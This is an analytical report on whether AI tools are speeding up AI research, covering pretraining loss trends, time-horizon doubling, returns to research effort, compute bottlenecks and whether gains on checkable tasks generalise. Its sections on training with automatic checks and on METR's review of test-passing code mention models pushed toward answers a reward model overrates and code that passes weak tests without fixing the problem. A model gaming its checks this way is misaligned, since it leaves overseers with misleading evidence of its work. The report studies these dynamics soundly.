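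In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports how models performed on code from the company's own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities for the correct token of 37 and 40 per cent. A later model, at about 0.76, or 47 per cent, was the first to produce the groundbreaking results in mathematics. Although these differences look small, Pachocki argues that new abilities have repeatedly appeared as the loss fell, and that nobody could have predicted which ones.

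Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.69. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one.

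Capability did not improve seven times as fast, however. The measure leaves out what happens after pretraining, including the training that produces reasoning models. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from those later stages, so users saw large improvements while the loss barely changed. Growth in Epoch's index sped up during the same years. If the measure understates progress during the slow stretch before 2026, a ratio that uses that stretch as its baseline will overstate the acceleration.

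The record is also limited. OpenAI says the amount of held-out text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so a better model can get the same score as a worse one. This could hide progress in 2024, but it would not by itself produce the steep fall in 2026.

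Even a perfect record of the loss would show when pretraining improved but not why. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes an ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed for about two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research, and used computing power it had not been able to use well before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition, which fits the date of the bend.

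OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, an average of roughly 0.04 a year. Even without any contribution from AI, steady research at that rate would give the same start and end points and a similar bend if most of the results were delayed and then released together.

OpenAI largely agrees with gw about the cause. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation. He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. This fits what the company's pretraining researchers said about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

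OpenAI's account does not refute METR's, which concerns a different company, Anthropic. METR also measured benchmark scores after all stages of training, and its estimate of AI's share applies to October. Still, the two accounts are not two independent pieces of evidence that AI has doubled the pace of progress. Compute and delayed human work can explain much of the change at OpenAI, and only METR's inquiry points to AI as the main cause.

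### Trends among public models

Outsiders can also track AI progress through the models that companies release. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, originally doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a later analysis, found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models up to 2025. In November 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

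METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success is doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase every year. That is very fast, but it is the same pace as in 2025. If the pace had doubled again in October 2025, the horizon would now be doubling every 1.8 months and growing about a hundredfold a year. The ECI also gives no sign of a faster pace. The horizon has doubled with about every five points on the ECI, so its current growth corresponds to about 17 points a year, which is how fast the best public score was rising before Anthropic's acceleration began.

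The measures changed pace at different times:

| Measure | Change of pace | New pace relative to old |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch's index | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| METR's time horizon, as estimated by Epoch | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's models on its own index | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 |

The first two changes came too early for AI research tools to explain much of them. The evidence for the last two relies heavily on companies' disclosures about themselves, and the figures for Anthropic include unreleased models. Public trends may lag behind internal ones, because a strong internal model's effect on research appears in the next generation of models, which the public sees months later. Estimates of time horizons this long are also imprecise, so a moderate acceleration could go unnoticed. A lasting doubling in the pace of progress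 across the industry would be hard to miss, and if the internal trend is real, it should show in public models during 2027.

### What a doubled pace does to the remaining work

The evidence now suggests that AI tools have sped up AI progress. At least one leading company is probably improving its models much faster than before, and AI is probably an important reason. But the pace of model improvement rises considerably less than individual output does. If Anthropic's staff are right that AI has multiplied their output by 12, that has only doubled the pace at which the company improves its models.

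That doubling halves the wait for AGI only if the remaining work resembles the work METR measured. Suppose again that 20 years of work remain at the old pace. METR's figure covers the whole process at Anthropic, including time spent waiting for chips or decisions, so those delays need no further adjustment and the 20 years would become 10. But the figure applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is less certain about broader ones. If half the remaining work concerns abilities on which progress has not sped up, that half still takes 10 years and the other half takes 5, for a total of 15 years.

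In both cases researchers have to solve the same problems as before, so a doubled pace is little evidence of how hard AGI is to build. The doubling would change the outlook far more if others followed. If the pace doubled every year, from 2 times the original pace in the first year to 4, 8 and 16 times, the 20 years of work would take less than three and a half years. For that to happen, each round of better models would have to speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the limited supply of chips.

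## Diminishing returns and the need for computing power

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about the running cost of today's models, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such a company employs now. Having a thousand times as many researchers would probably speed up progress by less than a thousand times, because researchers tend to use up the easier ideas first and need computing power to test the harder ones. If progress did speed up a thousandfold, AGI would not stay hard to build for long.

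### Why research slows down

Economists often describe the search for ideas with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In its AI version, L is research labour and A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much training computation to reach the same capability. Each year A grows by

δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the formula by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × L^λ × A^(−β), which falls as efficiency rises unless labour rises too. With β at 0.5 and a fixed staff, efficiency grows only half as fast once it has quadrupled.

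In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found this pattern in farming, drug development and computer hardware. They estimated that doubling the density of computer chips required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad gives the same pattern as one reason to doubt that AI will improve itself explosively, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper on the subject.

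The chip industry nevertheless kept up exponential progress for decades because it kept hiring more researchers. An automated AI company could add researchers much faster. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

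### A workforce that enlarges itself

If AI does all the research, a company that doubles its models' efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research labour then grows in proportion to efficiency, A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research effort, so the threshold is r = 1.

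Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months, roughly the historical rate. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, so the first three take 8, 7 and 6.1 months. The total time never exceeds about 62 months, however many doublings follow, so the formula gives infinite efficiency in a little over five years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. A formula can still describe progress well for a while, until progress reaches some limit that the formula leaves out. If we swap the two values, r is 0.67 and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

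A loop with r below 1 eventually dies out, but it could produce a lot of progress first. Suppose full automation gives a company 100 times as much research labour overnight. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.6, progress is at first 6.3 times as fast as before, and efficiency doubles about 13 times before the pace falls back to its old level. Those doublings take around three and a half years, compared with nearly nine at the old pace. AGI requires only a finite amount of progress, so researchers might reach it without self-sustaining acceleration.

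### How large r is

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by comparing how fast software had improved in each field with how fast the number of published papers had grown. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half.

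Such estimates have wide ranges. The table first lists figures from earlier work, which Tadepalli (2026) collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. His own estimate comes last and relies mainly on the computation needed to run finished models.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, from counts of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
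| Computer vision, from counts of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the top row has a range entirely above 1. Counts of papers are also a poor measure of research effort. For example, the transformer relies on "residual connections", which owe a lot to computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the people who worked on them. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. In logarithms, its computing budget grew by about 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85, while algorithmic efficiency in the field grew by 1.1. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, r is 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or 0.96. But this method leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Academic staff and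 computing power probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

The Jones model also, oddly, treats a better AI as equivalent to more AIs. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably change little. Tadepalli raises the same objection using human researchers. Under the model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

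Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If the share grows too slowly, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, much as in Amdahl's law. If only the share grows, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. In 49 per cent of his simulations, both exceed 1. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges in the simulations to span the published estimates, which rest on noisy data about past AI development. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 45 per cent of it.

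The figure of 3.45 depends on Tadepalli's assumption that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. On that basis, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. OpenAI's records contradict the assumption, because the success of its agents also depends heavily on the kind of work. If the work left to people is hard for reasons other than its length, longer horizons will automate less of it than he expects.

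### What one index point has to be worth

A value of r applies to a company whose research is fully automated, and no company has reached that point yet. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for research that people and AI do together. If the product of three numbers is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power.

The return to research and development (R&D) is the percentage by which efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Effort combines people, AI agents and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and get a value of 6.5 from the relation between models' scores and their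 training compute, so doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra scores two points more than Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

The remaining number is how much one more ECI point increases research effort, which nobody has measured directly. For the product to exceed 1, the increase has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Gaining a point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency, and with a return of 1, that takes about 15 per cent more research effort. If the better model adds at least that much effort, it adds enough to gain the next point.

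To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which is 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave no clear uplift with the first model and fourfold uplift with the second, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Reaching 15 per cent a point would have taken more than ninefold uplift.

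The 9 per cent is probably too high, as the paper acknowledges. The staff may have overestimated their uplift, and quadrupling their labour does not quadruple research effort, because experiments matter too. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for Anthropic's uplift would give only 6 per cent a point. But the threshold could also be too high. Published estimates of algorithmic progress, counting every stage of development, go up to tenfold a year. If that is right and inputs only tripled, the return to R&D is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. The finding that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which remains uncertain.

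Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to rise. They think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, a trend that an average over 16 points can hide. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 17 to 19 per cent, enough to pass the threshold. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would be unlikely to divert so much computing power from experiments unless the agents had become much more useful.

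Anthropic's figures don't show the rise so far. Its staff reported fourfold uplift in March and about twelvefold in October. Over those seven months its models gained around 15 points on the company's version of the index, if they kept to the recent average pace. Uplift therefore grew by about 7 or 8 per cent per point, slightly less than before. Both uplift figures come from informal polls, so this is only a rough check. There is also evidence that running more agents has weak returns. METR compared agents with people at speeding up the NanoGPT contest program, where human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain. Agents found their first gains more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

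The return to R&D is easy to confuse with r because both are λ/β in Jones's notation. When AI does all the research, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency provides 1 per cent more research labour, so λ/β alone determines the result. While people still do part of the work, λ/β has to be multiplied by the other two numbers. With a return of 1 and 9 per cent a point, the product is only about 0.6, whereas the same return would put fully automated research exactly on the threshold. This calculation also leaves out the inputs research needs besides labour.

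### Labour without more chips

Suppose that a company's research labour grows 100-fold while its experimental compute stays the same. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, the same measure that Kwa used for code and other work. If the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1, research output is

(½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or just under 2. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½, so output is (0.5 + 5)², or about 30. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of compute times labour, which gives 10.

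| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

If the elasticity is low, most of the new researchers are waiting for chips, but if it is high, they can make up for running fewer experiments by thinking harder about each one.

If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually caps research effort, and acceleration cannot last unless ideas get easier to find. At an elasticity of 1, more labour always helps, but its effect is scaled by its weight. Ho and Whitfill give computing power two-thirds of the weight, so they cut their estimates of r to a third. Even the estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

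Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per researcher, the two are good substitutes. On this reasoning, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

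They then measured compute by how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments close to the size of its largest models, and got an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra labour useless without extra experiments. If a company's research compute and its largest models both grow tenfold, it can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but no more near-frontier experiments than before. So although raw computing power got cheaper, the cost of near-frontier experiments rose faster than wages.

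Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had only one figure for how companies divide their compute, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

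The right unit for measuring computing power probably depends on the research. Raw computing power suits work on kernels, because researchers can test them on one chip. The number of near-frontier experiments suits work on new network designs, which AGI may need.

A limit can also be far off. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to the elasticity of 0.83 in the table. At that value, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold before a shortage of chips stopped further gains, which might be more than enough to reach AGI. A commenter on the post objects that the ratio of labour to compute has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson agrees that this makes very poor substitution less likely, but he thinks the point is weaker if researchers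 need near-frontier experiments.

### Algorithms that need scale

Computing power may also determine how useful an algorithm is. By one widely used estimate, language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more computation it needed. At small scale, the improvements they tested, combined with published estimates for those they could not test, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain.

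Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that grow with scale. The largest is the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one word at a time. In small experiments, the modern transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the switch improved efficiency by a factor of about 350 for the training runs of 2023. Better rules for dividing computation between model size and training data add a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the gains the researchers can reconstruct.

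This finding conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues that efficiency has come mostly from many small improvements. It suggests that progress depends more on rare ideas such as the transformer, which are harder to plan for and perhaps harder to automate. But the evidence is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million connections, and small errors in estimating how the LSTM's performance grows with size can substantially change the result. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and did not test improvements in data.

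If the finding holds, estimates of r need another correction. Researchers measured the yearly tripling of efficiency while training runs were growing rapidly, so some of the gain came from using known algorithms at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues show that such measurements can be misleading because they depend on the baseline. If a company trained the same modern design on more and more chips and discovered nothing, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

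Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula. The usual assumption is that capability C equals algorithmic quality times training compute, A × T, so that either can grow without the other. They replace it with

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Let T be 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. If the company then doubles its training compute to 200, C jumps to 40,000, because the better algorithms finally have enough computation to work with. In such a world, millions of automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon be inventing algorithms that nobody could use.

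They also give a good reason to doubt that we live in that world. Companies have been buying more chips every year, so they have looked for algorithms that do well with more chips. If the supply stopped growing, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because the richest companies have had little reason to look for them.

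### Getting more out of each experiment

Researchers already test most ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones, and Chan and colleagues note that this can work even from very small scales. If a company can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the frontier's size, it can run a thousand times as many. However, Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this raises the number of experiments only once. As frontier models grow, the small experiments have to grow with them, and computing power becomes scarce again unless researchers keep getting better at extrapolating.

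Extrapolating from small experiments can also lead to expensive mistakes. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published rules for using additional computing power, advising developers to put most of it into larger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and training data equally. Gundlach and colleagues trace the mistake partly to the small size of the original experiments. It did no harm at that scale and became expensive only in much larger models. Small tests can also make an algorithm look useless when it would help a large model. Josephson reports in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

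Another way to save compute is to choose experiments better. Even mediocre screening could have cut the number of tests behind each of Karpathy's successes by more than a third. AI engineers can also make each experiment use less compute, or stop a hopeless one early. This is probably where abundant labour can replace the most chips, which is one reason to think the elasticity is well above zero. But some results only appear in large runs, and choosing experiments better can't replace those runs.

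The supply of chips is growing. Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. More chips ease every limit described so far, and METR's inquiry at Anthropic found no strong evidence that limits on computing power for experiments would stop progress there within a year. Over a longer period, growth in computing power may slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds a year to the time needed to build it. On that assumption, a giant cluster that would arrive around 2030 if past trends continued would arrive around 2035 instead. Companies could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of the chips, but that would leave fewer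 for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues add that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

If AI progress comes to depend on new chips, AGI could remain years away even with excellent automated researchers, because the main obstacles would be factories, power supplies and budgets rather than a lack of ideas.

### The time a training run takes

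Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for its experiments. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. Adding chips shortens a run only up to a point, because each round of adjustments to the network has to finish before the next can begin. If AGI were ten generations of models away and each needed a three-month run, training alone would take two and a half years, however fast the researchers worked between runs.

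Ord examines what such delays do to an intelligence explosion. He defines the generation time as the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If it stays fixed, progress can never become infinitely fast (a mathematical singularity), no matter how quickly the improvements grow, but it can still become far faster than anything the industry has seen. Suppose that a company produces a new generation every three months, and that efficiency doubles in the first, quadruples in the second, and then rises 8-fold and 16-fold in the next two. After a year, efficiency is 1,024 times as high as at the start, compared with about three times at the historical rate.

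Developers can also shorten the wait. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, and so could make them progressively shorter. But a company must divide each gain between faster training and a better model. If efficiency doubles, it can train the same model in half the time or a model about 4.5 ECI points better in the same time. A company that always chose speed would only get the same model sooner, so it would do better to split the gains. Progress would then accelerate less than the efficiency figures suggest. Developers can also improve an existing model through further post-training, as they already do between large runs. Chan and colleagues are unsure how far either approach can go.

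Coordination also causes delays. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again from what they learned. In the Jones model, by contrast, enough researchers can make any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short.

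Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once, which better tools can raise. AI researchers have some advantages, since new copies need no training and can share code and notes instantly, but they tend to think alike. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If the tools for dividing up work improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, an r above 1 still leads to an explosion. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve too slowly, automation only raises progress to a faster, steady pace. Almost nobody has studied which of these is realistic. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as the NanoGPT contest, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one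 another's work.

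## Whether progress on checkable tasks becomes general ability

AI research could keep accelerating but produce systems that improve mainly at AI research. A company's tools for speeding up programs and proving theorems would keep getting better, while its models improved at about the old pace in teaching a class or managing a building project. In that case, AGI could stay hard to build despite excellent research tools. The outcome depends on how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to work that computers can't check.

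### Why training favours tasks with automatic checks

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and code comes from reinforcement learning with rewards based on automatic checks. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this method also suits formal logic, games, and factual questions whose answers can be checked against a database.

The time each check takes matters because training requires a huge number of attempts. A processor that takes one second to check a program can check a million in about 12 days. A lawyer who needed an hour to judge a contract would need about 500 years of full-time work to judge a million. Companies can avoid some of this work with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's ratings to predict which answers they would prefer. But its predictions contain errors, and training can push a model towards answers that the reward model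 overrates. Automatic checks avoid that problem, although wrong code can still pass a weak set of tests.

Computers can measure many of the results in AI research, such as the running time of a kernel or the loss on held-out text. Chan and colleagues contrast AI research with biology, where progress may have to rely on slower, noisier or costlier feedback from the real world. They also expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. That gives companies another reason to prefer tasks on which models can learn from their own attempts.

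### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by dividing AI capability into two kinds. Narrow capability, C1, helps find better algorithms, and broad capability, C2, is useful in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only C1 helps find the next improvement. AI research can therefore accelerate whether or not C2 improves as fast.

Suppose a company's agents find a way to train models with half the computation. The next model is better at improving training code, so the next discovery comes sooner. It also gives better advice to a shopkeeper considering a second shop, because it has learned more from its training data. But those data contain few reliable records of how such decisions turned out. It takes a year or two to find out whether a second shop makes money, and the shop may fail because of a new competitor rather than bad advice.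 The company can pay shopkeepers for their records, but faster agents can't shorten the wait for new results.

In symbols, let A be algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ the rate at which it improves, and let ε(Y, X) be the percentage by which Y rises when X rises by 1 per cent. With a fixed number of people and chips, progress in algorithms accelerates if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C1) × ε(C1, A) > 1

The first term covers the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones, and the product covers the loop through narrow capability. C2 does not appear. For broad capability to accelerate as well, the condition is

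ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C1) × ε(C1, A) + s > 1

where s is the percentage change in ε(C2, A) when A rises by 1 per cent. If each further gain in algorithms does less for broad capability than the last, s is negative. Suppose that the left side of the first condition comes to 1.2 and s is −0.3. Each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by about 15 per cent, while the growth rate of C2 falls by about 7 per cent. Broad capability still improves, but more and more slowly.

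A shortage of data can make s negative. One simple formula for the shop adviser treats its supply of records, D, as a second necessary input:

1/C2 = 1/A + 1/D

If D is 100 and A is 10, C2 is about 9. Making the algorithms ten times better raises C2 to 50, another tenfold gain raises it to 91, and a third raises it only to 99. If the left side of the first condition stays at 1.2, C2's growth speeds up until A reaches 25 and then slows. Broad ability could therefore speed up along with AI research for a while and later fall behind. With A at 1,000, doubling the number of records would raise C2 from 91 to 167, far more than any improvement in algorithms could.

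Cunningham and colleagues find a negative s plausible, partly because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. But they call the clean division between C1 and C2 a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and most coding, so it would affect the economy too. Companies can also earn more from better models and spend the money on collecting more data, though this loop is slower.

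They estimate that s is near zero for capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores on the index have risen by about the same amount with each doubling of training compute, across many orders of magnitude. The index leans towards programming and mathematics, so this pattern is better evidence about C1 than about C2.

### Three measures that sped up and one that did not

Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models on these three. A single straight line best fitted the scores on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which tests writing machine-learning programs.

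This looks like the pattern the C1 and C2 model predicts, but WeirdML is also a programming test that a computer can mark. It differs from the other tests in that models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of setup. If so, gains on some checkable tasks may not carry over even to a closely related one, which would be a worse sign for general ability than a failure to carry over to open-ended work.

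One benchmark is not enough to establish that. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the pace of progress. It also warns that developers have targeted programming and mathematics, and that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. None of the four measures covers such tasks, so the comparison cannot show whether it did.

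### Code that passes the tests

In programming, researchers can compare an automatic check with human judgement of the same work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI code changes that pass a benchmark's tests. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

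Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 per cent of these. After adjusting for that, the share of AI changes that maintainers would accept was still about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Some rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not fix the problem.

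The premise that AI research can accelerate without general ability is about progress, so the trend matters more than the size of the gap. METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but it considers this weak evidence. The difference is no longer statistically significant when the sample includes only the best model of each period, and it reverses in one of the three projects.

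Even if maintainers' acceptance rate clearly rose by fewer points per year than the pass rate, that would not show that passing the tests had become a worse sign of usable code. If maintainers always accepted half of the changes that pass, a rise in the pass rate from 40 to 80 per cent in a year would raise acceptance only from 20 to 40 per cent. There is also some evidence of progress beyond the tests. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, which the tests do not measure. All five models are at least a year old, and METR thinks that better prompting or a chance to respond to feedback might fix many of the remaining faults.

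### How checkable medical diagnosis is

Strong results in medicine seem to count against the idea that progress stays narrow. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with access to reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1 per cent. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3 per cent and the physicians 46.8 per cent.

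Most of this ability comes from the general-purpose model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5, with a short prompt and no panel, scored 78.9 per cent on the hard cases. It also notes that the comparison left out the specialists who would usually handle such cases.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the test works. Each case starts with a few sentences about the patient. The system then asks questions and orders medical tests, and a second language model, which has the full case file, reveals each finding only on request. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale written by physicians, and counts a 4 or 5 as correct.

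The investigation is open-ended, but a computer can mark the result. A company could train an AI system on such cases much as it would on mathematics problems. This is possible only because doctors had already found the answers, using scans, biopsies and sometimes weeks of observation. In terms of the model, hospitals had spent years producing the data that C2 needs. Many other professions keep no comparable archive of hard cases with agreed answers.

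Even medical answers are less certain than mathematical ones. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them. The emergency set includes only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and the study did not measure whether anyone's health improved. Microsoft plans a trial in which patients at a Boston hospital will talk to the system directly.

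Researchers at Harvard Medical School and the same hospital have already tested an OpenAI reasoning model in conditions somewhat closer to ordinary practice. Their cases included real emergency patients, assessed at several points between arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and at deciding how to manage care, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Decisions about care often have no single right answer, so the model's results on them are better evidence of broad ability than its diagnosis scores.

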